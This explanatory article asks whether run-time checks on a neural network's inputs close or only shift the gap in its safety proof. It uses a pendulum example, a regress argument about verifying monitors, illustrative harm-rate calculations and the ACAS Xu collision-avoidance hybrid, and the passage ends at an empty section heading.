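# Does checking inputs at run time close the gap in a neural network's safety proof, or only move it?

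## What does a run-time envelope check do, and which assumption is it meant to remove?

A run-time envelope check examines each input to a neural network while the network is in use and raises an alarm when the input falls outside the set for which engineers have proved something about the network's behaviour. Designers add such checks to systems where a network steers a physical machine, such as an aircraft or a robot arm, and a wrong output could injure somebody. After an alarm, a simpler controller takes over, the machine stops, or a person steps in.

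The need for a run-time check comes from how networks are made. Engineers can read conventional control software line by line, because its instructions determine what it does. Data largely determine the behaviour of a learned component, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a French working group of aerospace, railway and automotive specialists. Training adjusts a network on sampled situations. Davydov (2025) observes in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* that it typically gives no guarantee for situations away from the samples. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but usually only within a bounded set.

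### What a certificate covers

Write N for the network, x for an input and R for a set of inputs. A local certificate is a proof of a statement of this form:

for every x in R, the output N(x) has property P.

The certified region R is the set of all inputs that the network's local certificates cover. For an input outside R, the certificates do not establish whether the output has the property.

Suppose a motor at the base of a rod has to hold the rod upright, and a small network uses the rod's angle from the vertical (in radians) and its angular velocity (in radians per second) to choose the torque. The network has two hidden units. The first computes 2 × angle + velocity and replaces a negative result with zero. The second does the same with −2 × angle − velocity. The output, in newton-metres, is −3 times the first unit plus 3 times the second. The motor tolerates 6 newton-metres in either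 direction, so property P is that the output stays between −6 and 6. The engineers choose R to be the box where the angle is between −0.5 and 0.5 and the velocity is between −1 and 1.

Interval bound propagation, a method that Davydov uses, proves P by passing the limits of the box through the network one layer at a time, computing a lower and an upper bound for each unit from the bounds on the previous layer. In the example, 2 × angle + velocity stays between −2 and 2, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 2 and the output lies between −6 and 6. P therefore holds at every point in the box. The certificate cannot be used to tell whether P holds at a point outside it. At an angle of 0.52 and a velocity of 1.0, just outside the box, the network commands −6.12 newton-metres and P fails. At an angle of 0.55 and a velocity of 0, also outside, it commands −3.3 newton-metres and P holds.

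Published certificates often establish more demanding properties. Davydov also uses a pendulum, and proves that a condition called contraction holds on a rectangle of its states, which means that motions from different starting points converge. The certified region can also be made up of several boxes. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues divide the space of starting states and model parameters into hypercubes, verify each one separately, and take the union of those that pass.

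### The assumption that deployment adds

To conclude from the certificate that every output in operation has property P, an engineer also needs to assume that every input met in operation lies in R. This assumption is about the world in which the machine works, so no analysis of the network's weights can establish it.

In the systems that Ruchkin and colleagues study, verification assumes that the machine starts in a suitable state, that its motion roughly follows the model's equations, and that its sensor errors stay within known limits. They write that the guarantees are void when these assumptions do not hold, and that new ones are very hard to obtain while the machine is running because they require so much computation.

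A machine can also leave the certified region through its own motion. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) train a network to balance a pendulum, along with a function, V, that acts as a measure of distance from balance. They prove that V falls at every step from every state in a box, apart from a small neighbourhood of the balance point. This does not show that the pendulum stays in the box, since a state near a corner may lead to a state just outside where V is lower. They therefore compute the smallest value of V in a band around the box that is wide enough to contain every possible next state. They can prove that the pendulum never leaves the box only if it starts from a state inside the box where V is below that value. The proof holds for the equations of motion they wrote down, so a knock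 that those equations leave out can still push the pendulum outside.

### From sensor to fallback

An envelope detector checks each input at run time and either accepts it as lying inside R or raises an alarm. An exit occurs when an input lies outside R during operation. The fallback is the response to an alarm, which can be a simpler controller taking over, a stop, or a handover to a human.

1. The sensor measures the machine's state and sends the reading to the detector and the network.
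2. The detector compares the reading with the limits of R.
3. The network computes its command.
4. A switch passes the network's command to the motor if the detector accepted the reading.
5. If the detector raised an alarm, the switch blocks the network's command and gives control to the fallback.

On the balancing machine, the detector makes four comparisons, two for the angle and two for the velocity, and the fallback might be a mechanical brake. Suppose someone bumps the bench. One reading gives an angle of 0.50 and a velocity of 1.0. This is on the edge of the box, which counts as inside, so the switch sends the network's command of −6 newton-metres to the motor. Twenty milliseconds later the angle is 0.52, so the detector raises an alarm, the switch discards the network's command of −6.12, and the brake clamps the rod.

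The run-time check is meant to remove the assumption that inputs stay inside R during operation. The certificate applies to any input in R, and the check stops the network's output from reaching the motor for any other input. This reasoning requires a detector that detects every input outside R, and the dispute is over whether that requirement only moves the original assumption.

This design descends from the Simplex architecture, in which an uncertified advanced controller runs the machine until a certified decision module detects danger and gives control to a certified baseline controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) credits Simplex to Sha and colleagues, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about twenty years earlier.

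*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same idea for learned controllers as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller proposes an action and the run-time mechanism decides whether it takes effect. A well-documented case from practice involves a human pilot instead of a network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts how a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016 and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground collision avoidance system predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

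That system detects an approaching collision, whereas an envelope detector, as the term is used here, detects when the machine leaves the certified region, where the proof holds. The machine can be safe outside that region, in a state nobody has yet extended the proof to. It can also be in danger inside the region if property P leaves out the relevant hazard.

A fallback can be much less capable than the network, but it has to work from whatever state the machine is in when the alarm sounds. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car driving towards a wall. At two feet away and 100 miles per hour, the car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but braking can no longer save it. In their simplified model, a vehicle that can brake at 1 metre per second squared and is 2 metres from the wall must be moving at no more than 2 metres per second to stop in time. If the alarm sounds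 when the vehicle is that close and moving faster, it is too late, even if the detector has correctly found the edge of its region. Designers therefore often leave a buffer and switch to the fallback before the machine reaches the boundary.

Designs also differ in whether and when the main controller regains control after a switch. In the traditional Simplex scheme, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the baseline controller keeps control permanently. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the backup keeps control until a separate release condition holds, and unlatched if control returns as soon as the trigger clears. On the balancing machine, an unlatched system might switch between the network and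 the brake many times a second while the rod hovers near 0.5 radians.

### Missed exits and false alarms

A detector can be wrong in two ways. One is a missed exit, which is an exit that raises no alarm. Suppose a programmer types 0.55 as the upper limit for the angle where the certificate has 0.5. The reading with angle 0.52 and velocity 1.0 now passes, and a command of −6.12 newton-metres reaches a motor built for 6. A reading with angle 0.53 and zero velocity also passes. It does no harm, since the network commands only −3.18 newton-metres, but it is still a missed exit because the machine has acted on an output that no proof covers.

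A false alarm is an alarm on an input that lies inside R. If the programmer had typed 0.45, the detector would apply the brake at an angle of 0.47, where the certificate still holds.

Ruchkin and colleagues treat the errors asymmetrically: false alarms are safe and missed alarms are not. That is reasonable for a bench pendulum with a brake. In an aircraft a false alarm has a price of its own, and Hobbs and colleagues report the view of one pilot that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. (Their "missed detection" is a failure to notice an imminent safety violation, which is narrower than a missed exit.)

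A detector is complete if it misses no exits from the envelope. Some authors call this property soundness, but others use "sound" for a different guarantee, so "complete" is less ambiguous.

### Three meanings of "envelope"

Engineers use the word "envelope" for at least three different sets of inputs, and a detector built for one does not work for another.

The first is an explicit certified set, like the box above. For a network that reads camera images, a box of pixel values would be too large to verify and hard to specify. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes an alternative. Engineers run the whole data set through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each unit in one of its later layers, adding a small margin. They then try to prove that no combination of values within those limits leads to an unsafe output. Any resulting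 guarantee applies only within the limits, so a run-time monitor checks whether each new image produces values inside them. Although the limits come from data, the monitor checks for exactly the set that the proof covers.

The second meaning is resemblance to the training data. A detector that checks for this is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, though Cheng and colleagues remark that the underlying concept is only ambiguously defined in machine learning. *Safe AI* (2022) suggests using the distance between an input and the training inputs to measure uncertainty about the network's output. The network's own confidence can be a very unreliable alternative. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned a digit to about 4,000 of them with a probability of at least 0.95.

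Other detectors check activations inside the network. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records which units are on or off for each training example and raises an alarm when a new input produces an unseen pattern. The paper calls this method sound because every pattern it reports as unseen really is unseen. However, this guarantee doesn't limit how many strange inputs produce a familiar pattern and pass. In an example from *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021), the network puts the points (0.15, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5) in the same class, but the monitor finds the first inside a box built from earlier data and the second outside every such box. These boxes are not backed by a proof about the network's outputs.

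The third meaning is the operating conditions listed in a specification, such as daylight, dry roads and a top speed, which engineers call the operational design domain. Cheng and colleagues note that developers often write down only part of it and leave the rest implicit in the data they collected. A detector that checks only the written part will accept some conditions that the designers never meant to allow. The machine's sensors may also be unable to observe some of the conditions.

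The balancing machine shows how the three differ. If the training data came from a rod that rarely swung far, an angle of 0.45 with a velocity of 0.9 looks unfamiliar, and an OOD detector may raise an alarm although the certificate covers the point. The detector can also make the opposite error. Ledesma Martin and Pauli draw training states from a region larger than the domain they first set out to verify, so a state outside that domain can closely resemble the training data, and an OOD detector would probably not flag it. Suppose instead that the specification allows rods of up to 200 grams and someone fits a 300-gram rod. Both readings may stay inside the box, and the torque limit still holds because it concerns only the network's output. But a certificate that the rod stays upright would no longer apply, since its proof used a model of the lighter rod.

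Ruchkin and colleagues raise the same difficulty for road vehicles, noting that if a camera image of a stop sign is out of distribution (OOD), it is unclear how far this undermines a proof that the car will not collide. An alarm from an OOD detector may still be a good reason for caution, but neither an alarm nor its absence establishes whether the system is inside the envelope where the certificate applies.

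### What a safety case is

Certificates and detectors inform decisions about real use through a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with proofs, test results or analyses. For the balancing machine, the main claim might be that, on a given laboratory bench, the rod will not strike anyone. The certificate would support the claim about torque inside the box, tests of the switch would support the claim that the brake engages in time, and measurements would support the claim about sensor error. What counts as acceptable depends on the field. In commercial aviation, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at a probability of one in a billion. A safety case must also state its residual claims, which are those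 it still needs once the certificates and the detector are in place.

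## Does adding a detector remove the assumption or only move it?

Once engineers fit a detector to the balancing machine, they can drop the claim that the rod stays inside the certified box, but they must now claim that the detector raises an alarm every time the rod leaves the box and that the brake copes with every alarm. The objection to run-time checks starts from the fact that the engineers added the detector to remove an assumption they could not verify, and now have an unverified assumption about the detector.

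### The regress argument

People who build monitors have raised this worry themselves. A monitor is a program that watches a running system and responds when a stated property fails, so an envelope detector is one kind. Laurent, Goodloe and Pike (2015), in *Assuring the Guardians*, argue that a monitor can act as the last line of defence for a highly critical system only if people can trust it. They expect monitors to become as prone to error as the systems they watch, because engineers will use them to check increasingly complex properties. *Bounded Loops* (2026) similarly argues that a hand-written check that decides whether an AI agent's work meets its requirements becomes one more thing that somebody has to measure.

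The same problem arises for mathematical proofs. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) collects several statements of it. The paper quotes Calude and colleagues, who observe that if the person or program checking a proof can make a mistake, another has to check the checker, and so on until no checkers are left. The philosopher James Fetzer, writing about software, asked "How do we verify the verifiers?" and saw that the question could lead to a regress.

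None of these works concerns the certified region of a neural network. A reconstruction that joins their points and applies them to an envelope detector runs as follows:

1. A safety argument for a network with an envelope detector needs three claims: the local certificates are correct, the detector is complete, and the fallback is safe whenever it takes control.
2. Nobody has proved that the detector is complete.
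3. Any proof of completeness would rest on further assumptions, for instance that the sensor reports the true angle and that the compiler translated the detector's code correctly.
4. Those assumptions need a check of their own, which will rest on assumptions in turn.
Conclusion: the safety argument always contains an assumption that nobody has verified.

Showing that the detector is complete involves two different tasks. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) distinguish validating a monitor from verifying it. Validation shows that the monitor enforces the property its designers intended, while verification shows that the compiled code does what the monitor's specification says. The programmer's slip of typing 0.55 where the certificate has 0.5 is a failure of validation, since the code may enforce the wrong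 limit correctly. A compiler bug that swapped "greater than" for "less than" would be a failure of verification.

Premise 2, that nobody has proved completeness, usually holds, but it has exceptions. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026), most run-time verification tools in use are unverified programs. The paper's own detector, which looks for clashes between AI agents working on shared data, has a machine-checked proof that it is sound and complete. The proof was possible because the detector examines a finished record of operations, which contains everything needed to decide whether a clash took place. Engineers with a proof like this can reject premise 2, but premise 3 still applies because the proof has its own assumptions.

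### How a chain of checks can end

If every check needs another check, the chain can go on forever, loop back to an earlier check, or stop at an unchecked assumption. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma. Engineering has examples of all three.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, presents a theorem about an AI system that can carry out any computation and modify itself. A supervisor that verified everything such a system might do would have to be able to represent all of that behaviour, so it would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor too. However many supervisors there are, the top one remains uncertified. The theorem assumes that the supervisor must verify the system's full behaviour, and the preprint excludes the case where a supervisor checks only some decidable part of it. The detector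 on the balancing machine falls under that exception, because it can establish that 0.52 is greater than 0.5 without representing anything the network might do.

Endless chains of questions also turn up in ordinary safety work. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues complain that people writing safety cases often include anything that might bear on safety, a rule that gives them no reason to stop. Their worked example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The safety argument refers to the pump's design document, so somebody has to ask whether the document is accurate, and then whether the word processor could have corrupted it. One could go on to ask how anybody would know about corrupted files, and who checks the reports of corruption.

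A chain is circular when a check relies on the thing it should be checking. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) identifies this problem in monitors that predict a vehicle's motion or estimate its state from noisy sensors. These monitors use models of the vehicle's motion and perception, whose accuracy the engineers are trying to establish. In the paper's example, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline along the sea floor, and the safety proof assumes that a perception network reports the distance to the pipe to within a fixed error. Checking this assumption directly would require the true distance, but the vehicle can only estimate it from its sonar and perception software. In murky water the reported distance may be meaningless but still within the limits of R, so a detector that checks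 those limits may miss the error.

A checker that certifies itself is the most direct form of circular reasoning. Yampolskiy notes that people often suggest self-checking as a way out of the regress, but that a self-verifier may contain an error that makes it wrongly report its own correctness. *Bootstrapping Compiler Verifiers* also describes a mathematical obstacle for a checker that accepts a program only with a proof, in some theory T, that the program meets its specification. To certify itself, the checker would need a proof in T that every program it accepts meets its specification. T could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible for a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic.

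Scott and colleagues leave some assumptions unproved, and they list them. Their work concerns Copilot, a language NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. A compiler turns each monitor into C code, and a tool called CopilotVerifier then tries to prove that the code and the original monitor give the same outputs on the same inputs. The tool found several bugs. In one, the generated code for the sign function returned 1 for an input of zero, where the language's definition gives 0. Scott and colleagues still have to trust the C compiler, the logical description of what compiled code does, and the logical description of what Copilot programs mean. They write that they have no robust test of the Copilot description beyond careful engineering and comparison by hand.

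Laurent and colleagues' proofs about monitors also rest on an assumption, that 64-bit numbers behave like ordinary integers and can grow without limit. One of the proofs establishes that a Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, always stays above zero. This is true of integers. In 64-bit arithmetic, however, a sum that grows too large wraps round and starts again from the bottom, and the sequence reaches zero after about 1.4 × 10^19 steps. At a billion steps per second that would take over 400 years, so it hardly matters here, but in another monitor an overflow could come within minutes.

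### What can support the last assumption

The assumptions at the end of Scott and colleagues' chain are unproven, but some evidence supports them. The C compiler is well tested, and the Copilot compiler generates code only in a well-understood subset of C. Another tool that uses the same description of compiled code has been run on many problems from a software verification competition.

Premise 4 of the regress argument requires a check, which does not have to be a proof. Paulson (2025) makes this point in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* about programmers, who normally assume that the hardware works and the compiler is correct. He writes that every such assumption needs some kind of attention, though not necessarily formal verification.

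Hawkins and colleagues say engineers should break a claim down until no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence supports it. Engineers may tolerate a remaining gap if the effort they have put into addressing it is proportionate to its risk. They judge that risk by asking how likely contrary evidence is to exist and how badly it would damage the main argument. For the insulin pump, Hawkins and colleagues accept the word processor because nobody has reported this kind of fault in it and tests of the finished pump would expose a mistake in the document.

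The tests are the better of these two reasons. A lack of reports is weak evidence if nobody was looking for the fault, but a test of the finished pump could reveal a mistake no matter how it got into the document.

Hawkins and colleagues put the reasons for trusting a safety argument into a separate "confidence argument". Someone could then ask for reasons to trust the confidence argument, which may seem to restart the regress. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) argues that engineers who have justified confidence in every premise and every inference already have confidence in the conclusion, so they do not need another argument to supply it. Justifying the premises is still the difficult part, but the number of premises is finite.

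### The strong form and the weak form

The regress argument can support either a weak conclusion, that a detector always leaves some claim unproved, or a strong one, that adding a detector gains nothing.

The weak form is very hard to dispute, but it also applies to almost everything else in the machine. The certificate relies on the program that checked it, the compiler that translated that program, and the chip that ran it, and any of these could be faulty. The brake has a spring that could break. If an unproved claim were a reason to leave out the detector, it would also be a reason to leave out the brake and the certificate.

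The strong form needs a step beyond the four premises. Even Yampolskiy, who treats the regress as a fundamental limit on what anybody can verify, does not take that step. He writes that a chain of verifiers never gives a complete guarantee but does give a rising probability of correctness, in which case another check has some value.

Adding a detector can improve a safety argument even if it doesn't reduce the number of unproved claims. The argument used to depend on one big unproved assumption, and now depends on at least one unproved claim about the detector and perhaps another about the fallback. Someone could cite that count to argue that the detector only moves the assumption, but counting ignores how likely each claim is to be true. It is better to depend on a claim that is very likely to be true than on one that is likely to be false, even if nobody can prove either.

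### Why the new claim is weaker

Call the original assumption A and the claim about the detector D:

- A: no exits ever occur.
- D: no exit is missed.

If A is true, there are no exits for the detector to miss, so D is also true, even if the detector is broken and never raises an alarm. But D can be true when A is false. For example, if someone bumps the bench and the angle reaches 0.52, A is false, but D is still true if the detector raises an alarm and catches every other exit too.

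D is therefore strictly weaker than A logically, meaning that it is true whenever A is true and in some other situations too. So D is at least as probable as A, whatever evidence an assessor has. D is more probable if the assessor thinks there is any chance that exits will occur and the detector will catch them all.

D cannot replace A by itself, however. If A is true, the certificate covers every command that the network sends to the motor. If only D is true, there may be times when the fallback is in control, and the safety argument then needs a third claim:

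- F: the fallback is safe every time it takes control.

A does not imply F, because a detector can raise an alarm when no exit has occurred. Suppose, though, that A is true and that the fallback is safe on false alarms. Since there are no exits, every alarm is a false alarm, so the fallback is safe on every alarm and F is true. D is also true, for the reason already given. The new safety argument therefore needs nothing beyond what the old one assumed, except that the fallback must be safe on false alarms. (It also needs a switch that works, which can be counted as part of the detector.)

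The response to a false alarm must also be safe after it ends. If the brake clamped the rod and its release then swung the rod out of the box, the false alarm would have caused the exit.

This disproves the strong form as a statement about logic, because engineers who move from A to D replace a stronger claim with a weaker one. It does not show that the machine is safer. If the fallback hurts people on false alarms, it could do more damage than the exits it prevents, and determining whether it does requires numbers.

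### The exchange in numbers

The figures below are invented for illustration and do not describe any real machine. Suppose that:

- exits occur at a rate e = 0.001 per hour, or once in 1,000 hours;
- the detector misses a share m = 0.05 of them;
- false alarms occur at a rate f = 0.01 per hour, or once in 100 hours;
- the fallback fails and does harm with probability g = 0.01 each time it takes control.

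Suppose also that every exit does harm unless the fallback handles it. Without a detector, harm then occurs at the same rate as exits, 0.001 per hour. With a detector, the rate of harm is

H = em + e(1 − m)g + fg.

The term em is the rate of exits that the detector misses, 0.00005 per hour. The term e(1 − m)g is the rate of exits that the detector catches but the fallback fails to handle, 0.0000095. The term fg is the rate of false alarms on which the fallback does harm, 0.0001. The total is about 0.00016 per hour, or one harmful event in roughly 6,300 hours. The detector has cut the rate of harm to about a sixth, even though it misses some exits, the fallback sometimes fails, and there are ten times as many false alarms as exits.

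False alarms account for over 60 per cent of the remaining harm. A complete detector, with m equal to zero and everything else unchanged, would reduce the total to 0.00011. Halving the false alarms would reduce it by almost exactly the same amount. On these figures, a team that worked only on proving completeness would be addressing a smaller source of harm than false alarms, and making the detector more cautious could increase the harm from false alarms.

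The detector stops being worthwhile when H equals e. For false alarms, this happens at

f = e(1 − m)(1 − g)/g ≈ 0.094 per hour,

which is about one false alarm every 11 hours. The same equation gives a break-even value for each of the other error rates, with the remaining quantities at their original values.

| Quantity | Starting value | Value at which the detector gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exits missed, m | 0.05 | 0.90 |
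| False alarms per hour, f | 0.01 | 0.094 |
| Probability that the fallback fails, g | 0.01 | 0.087 |

The value for m matters to the regress argument. Nobody has proved that this detector is complete, but it would have to miss about nine exits in ten to provide no benefit, and engineers can rule that out with far less evidence than a proof of completeness would require. They may need much better evidence if the safety case has to meet a strict limit on harm. In some cases, an assessor will have no figure for m, only a probability that the detector contains any dangerous fault.

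Some of the assumptions behind these numbers favour the detector. The most important is that every unhandled exit does harm, although a machine can be safe outside R. In the underwater example from Ruchkin and colleagues, the proof assumes that the obstacle detector never misses an obstacle, but this assumption doesn't affect safety when the vehicle has already detected the obstacle in front of it.

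Suppose only a share h of exits would do harm if nobody intervened. The rate of harm is eh without a detector and emh + e(1 − m)g + fg with one. These rates are equal when h is about 0.115. If fewer than about one exit in nine would do harm, the machine is safer without the detector, because the fallback causes more harm than it prevents.

A detector with these error rates also makes things worse if every unhandled exit does harm but exits occur less than about once in 9,400 hours. The less often the machine leaves R, the fewer false alarms the detector can raise before it does more harm than good.

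Using a single value of g for all alarms is another simplification. Real exits may well be harder for the fallback to handle than false alarms, since the machine may already be in trouble when the fallback takes over. If the fallback failed on half of all real exits but still on only one in a hundred false alarms, the rate of harm would rise to about 0.00063 per hour. That is four times the original result, but still below the rate of 0.001 per hour with no detector.

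### What happens if the detector leads to wider use

The proof that D is weaker than A assumes that both claims are about the same machine, used in the same way. It no longer applies if the detector changes how people use the machine. For example, even if no exits occur on a quiet laboratory bench, the detector could miss one on a moving trolley.

This kind of change is often the reason for having a monitor. Scott and colleagues observe that engineers increasingly want to build autonomous systems with machine learning, and that traditional methods cannot assure such systems. They propose run-time verification as a way to address this. A system that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory may go into service because it has a monitor. Hawkins and colleagues list limits on the conditions of use among the remedies for a gap in a safety argument, and an operator who has bought a detector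 may see it as a reason to lift those limits.

Let the exit rate rise from e to a new value e′ while m, f and g stay the same. The rate of harm is now e′m + e′(1 − m)g + fg, and it gets back to the original 0.001 per hour when

e′ = (e − fg)/(m + (1 − m)g) ≈ 0.015 per hour.

This is about fifteen times the original exit rate, or one exit every 66 hours. If the operator moves the balancing machine from the bench to a trolley and the rod leaves the box that often, people are in as much danger per hour as they were before the machine had a detector. They may be in more danger overall if the operator also runs the machine for longer.

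Fifteenfold is probably too high. Rougher conditions are likely to produce more false alarms as well as more exits, because the rod spends more time near the edge of the box. If false alarms rise in proportion to exits, the gain disappears at about a sixfold increase. New conditions can also produce kinds of exit that the detector's designers did not anticipate, such as a vibration that disturbs the angle sensor. If the share of missed exits doubles to 0.10 while false alarms stay at their original rate, the gain disappears at about an eightfold increase.

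If the detector were complete, with m at zero, and false alarms stayed at their original rate, exits from the certified region could become ninety times as frequent before the harm returned to its old level. The engineers would no longer have to assume that the machine never leaves the region, but they would still need evidence of roughly how often it does.

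## When can a detector's completeness be proved, and what does the proof rest on?

Engineers can prove a detector complete when the certified region is a list of boxes defined by ranges of quantities the machine measures. On the balancing machine, a reading that passes all four of the detector's comparisons lies in the box by definition. The same argument works for a thousand boxes in six variables. Each box needs up to twelve comparisons, and the detector accepts a reading only if it passes every comparison for at least one box.

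The proof has to cover the code that runs, and small details in that code can break it. Most processors store fractions in a format that includes a special value called "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value comes out false. If a faulty angle reading has this value, the check "raise an alarm if the angle is above 0.5 or below −0.5" raises no alarm, but the check "accept if the angle is between −0.5 and 0.5, otherwise raise an alarm" does. The two checks are equivalent for ordinary numbers, so a proof that ignores the special value would hold for both.

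Rounding can cause a similar failure. If the network receives the angle to three decimal places and the detector receives it to two, an angle of 0.504 reaches the detector as 0.50 and passes. At a velocity of 1.0, the network then commands −6.024 newton-metres, which is over the motor's limit.

The proof depends more on the sensor for some properties than for others. The torque limit holds for any reading in the box, even a wrong one, but a certificate that the rod stays upright depends on the true angle. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.01 radians, a reading of 0.50 may come from a rod at 0.51, so the detector should accept readings only up to 0.49. It is then complete for the true angle as long as the error never exceeds 0.01, and only measurements of the sensor can support that bound.

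### A collision-avoidance network with a list of exceptions

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) applies a box check to ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones and air taxis on how to avoid mid-air collisions. ACAS Xu is part of the ACAS X family, developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration. Once a second, it works out where the other aircraft is, where it is heading, how fast both are flying and how soon they will be at similar heights. It then looks up the situation in tables that engineers computed in advance and selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

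The tables take up about 4 gigabytes, and few memory devices that large meet the requirements for aircraft equipment. Neural networks trained to imitate the tables are much smaller, although published figures differ. Damour and colleagues give 150 megabytes for an earlier set of 45 networks, while slides by Pagetti (2023) give 3 megabytes. However, a network sometimes gives a different advisory from the table, most often at short range, where a wrong advisory is most dangerous.

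The hybrid design uses the network where it provably agrees with the table and keeps an extract of the table for everywhere else. The engineers prepare it before flight:

1. They divide the space of inputs into boxes, using the table's grid points as corners.
2. For each box, they list every advisory that the table can give inside it.
3. They try to prove that the network gives only advisories from that list throughout the box. A fast tool called DeepPoly goes first and answers either "yes" or "unknown". Two slower tools, Reluplex and Planet, deal with the unknowns.
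4. They store the boxes that fail, along with the part of the table that covers them.

In flight, a check module compares the current situation with the stored boxes. If the situation falls in one of them, the table extract supplies the advisory. Otherwise, the network does. The certified region is therefore the set of boxes that passed, the check module is the envelope detector, and the table extract is the fallback.

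DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each network design, while the slower tools took between 48 and 63 hours. The failed boxes for the earlier networks fill 974 kilobytes, which is roughly 41,000 boxes at 24 bytes per box. For two designs that Damour and colleagues trained themselves, the failed boxes fill about 4 kilobytes per design, or about 170 boxes.

False alarms do very little harm in this design because the aircraft then follows the table's advisory, as it would without a network.

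Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs will be exactly the same as the table's, but the property they check is weaker. In 87 per cent of boxes the table gives a single advisory, so a network that passes the check must give the same one. In the other boxes the table gives two or more advisories, and the network may switch between them at a different point from the table.

Fixing the speeds leaves a bigger gap. Covering all five variables that describe a horizontal encounter would take about 36.8 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues fix the aircraft's own speed at 438 feet per second and the other aircraft's at 414, which leaves three variables (the distance and two angles) and 304,000 boxes. They argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, since the decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. That may be true, but an encounter at any other pair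 of speeds is strictly an exit from the region the proof covers, and a check that compares only the distance and the angles will miss it.

If the system stores the boxes that failed instead of those that passed, it also needs a separate check that every input is within range. An input beyond the outer edge of the grid matches no stored box, so the detector would otherwise not flag it.

### Whether the reference table is safe

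If engineers closed all of these gaps, they would have proved that the hybrid system behaves like the table, and its safety would depend on whether the table's advisories are safe. Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement because it belongs to a standard that aviation authorities have recognised. In their safety case, they answer the objection that standardised data may not be sufficient with simulations that compare the hybrid design with the original tables. These could reveal where the two disagree, but not bad advice that the network had copied from the table. In a follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) develop reusable argument patterns for ACAS Xu, based on an aviation standard that was still in draft.

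Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found both safe and questionable advice in some related tables. They examined run 13, a development version of ACAS Xa, the variant for airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend rather than turn. Because the variant and version differ, their results do not establish whether the Xu tables contain similar errors.

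They first worked out a "safe region" of positions and speeds for each advisory. They proved in a theorem prover that if the other aircraft is in this region and the pilot follows the advisory, the two aircraft will not come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They then compared these regions with the table's advisory at each of its roughly 649 billion grid points.

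Assuming that the pilot takes three seconds to react, 2.3 per cent of the points, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another would have met it. The other 97.7 per cent were "safe or unresolvable", which includes situations where no available advisory could meet the condition. A smaller study of run 12 by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, counts safe and unresolvable situations separately. Of about 4.5 million head-on situations, 44,306 failed the condition, and in 11,524 of those the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to help.

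In one counterexample from run 13, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both carried on, they would cross in altitude and then pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table advises the pilot not to climb, so the aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the other one passes within 70 feet of its altitude. The developers traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing and began to improve the estimate.

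The full system might still prevent a collision in a counterexample, because Jeannin and colleagues assume that the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely, while the real system can strengthen or reverse it. They also leave out the system's in-flight corrections, such as those near the ground. Other assumptions, such as straight-line flight and perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, make the result look better than it might be in practice. They also checked only the grid points, although the system interpolates between them and, in the middle of a cell, can select an advisory that isn't the best at any of the cell's corners.

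The original system, which had no network, already relied on the claim that the table's advisories are safe, so the need to trust the table is not a problem specific to the hybrid design. Someone who accepted the original system has to accept only two more claims, one about the network's agreement with the table and one about the check module. This answers the regress argument well when a network replaces a component that people already trust. It doesn't apply to most networks, because developers often train a network precisely when they have no table of correct answers.

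### Monitors derived from a proof about motion

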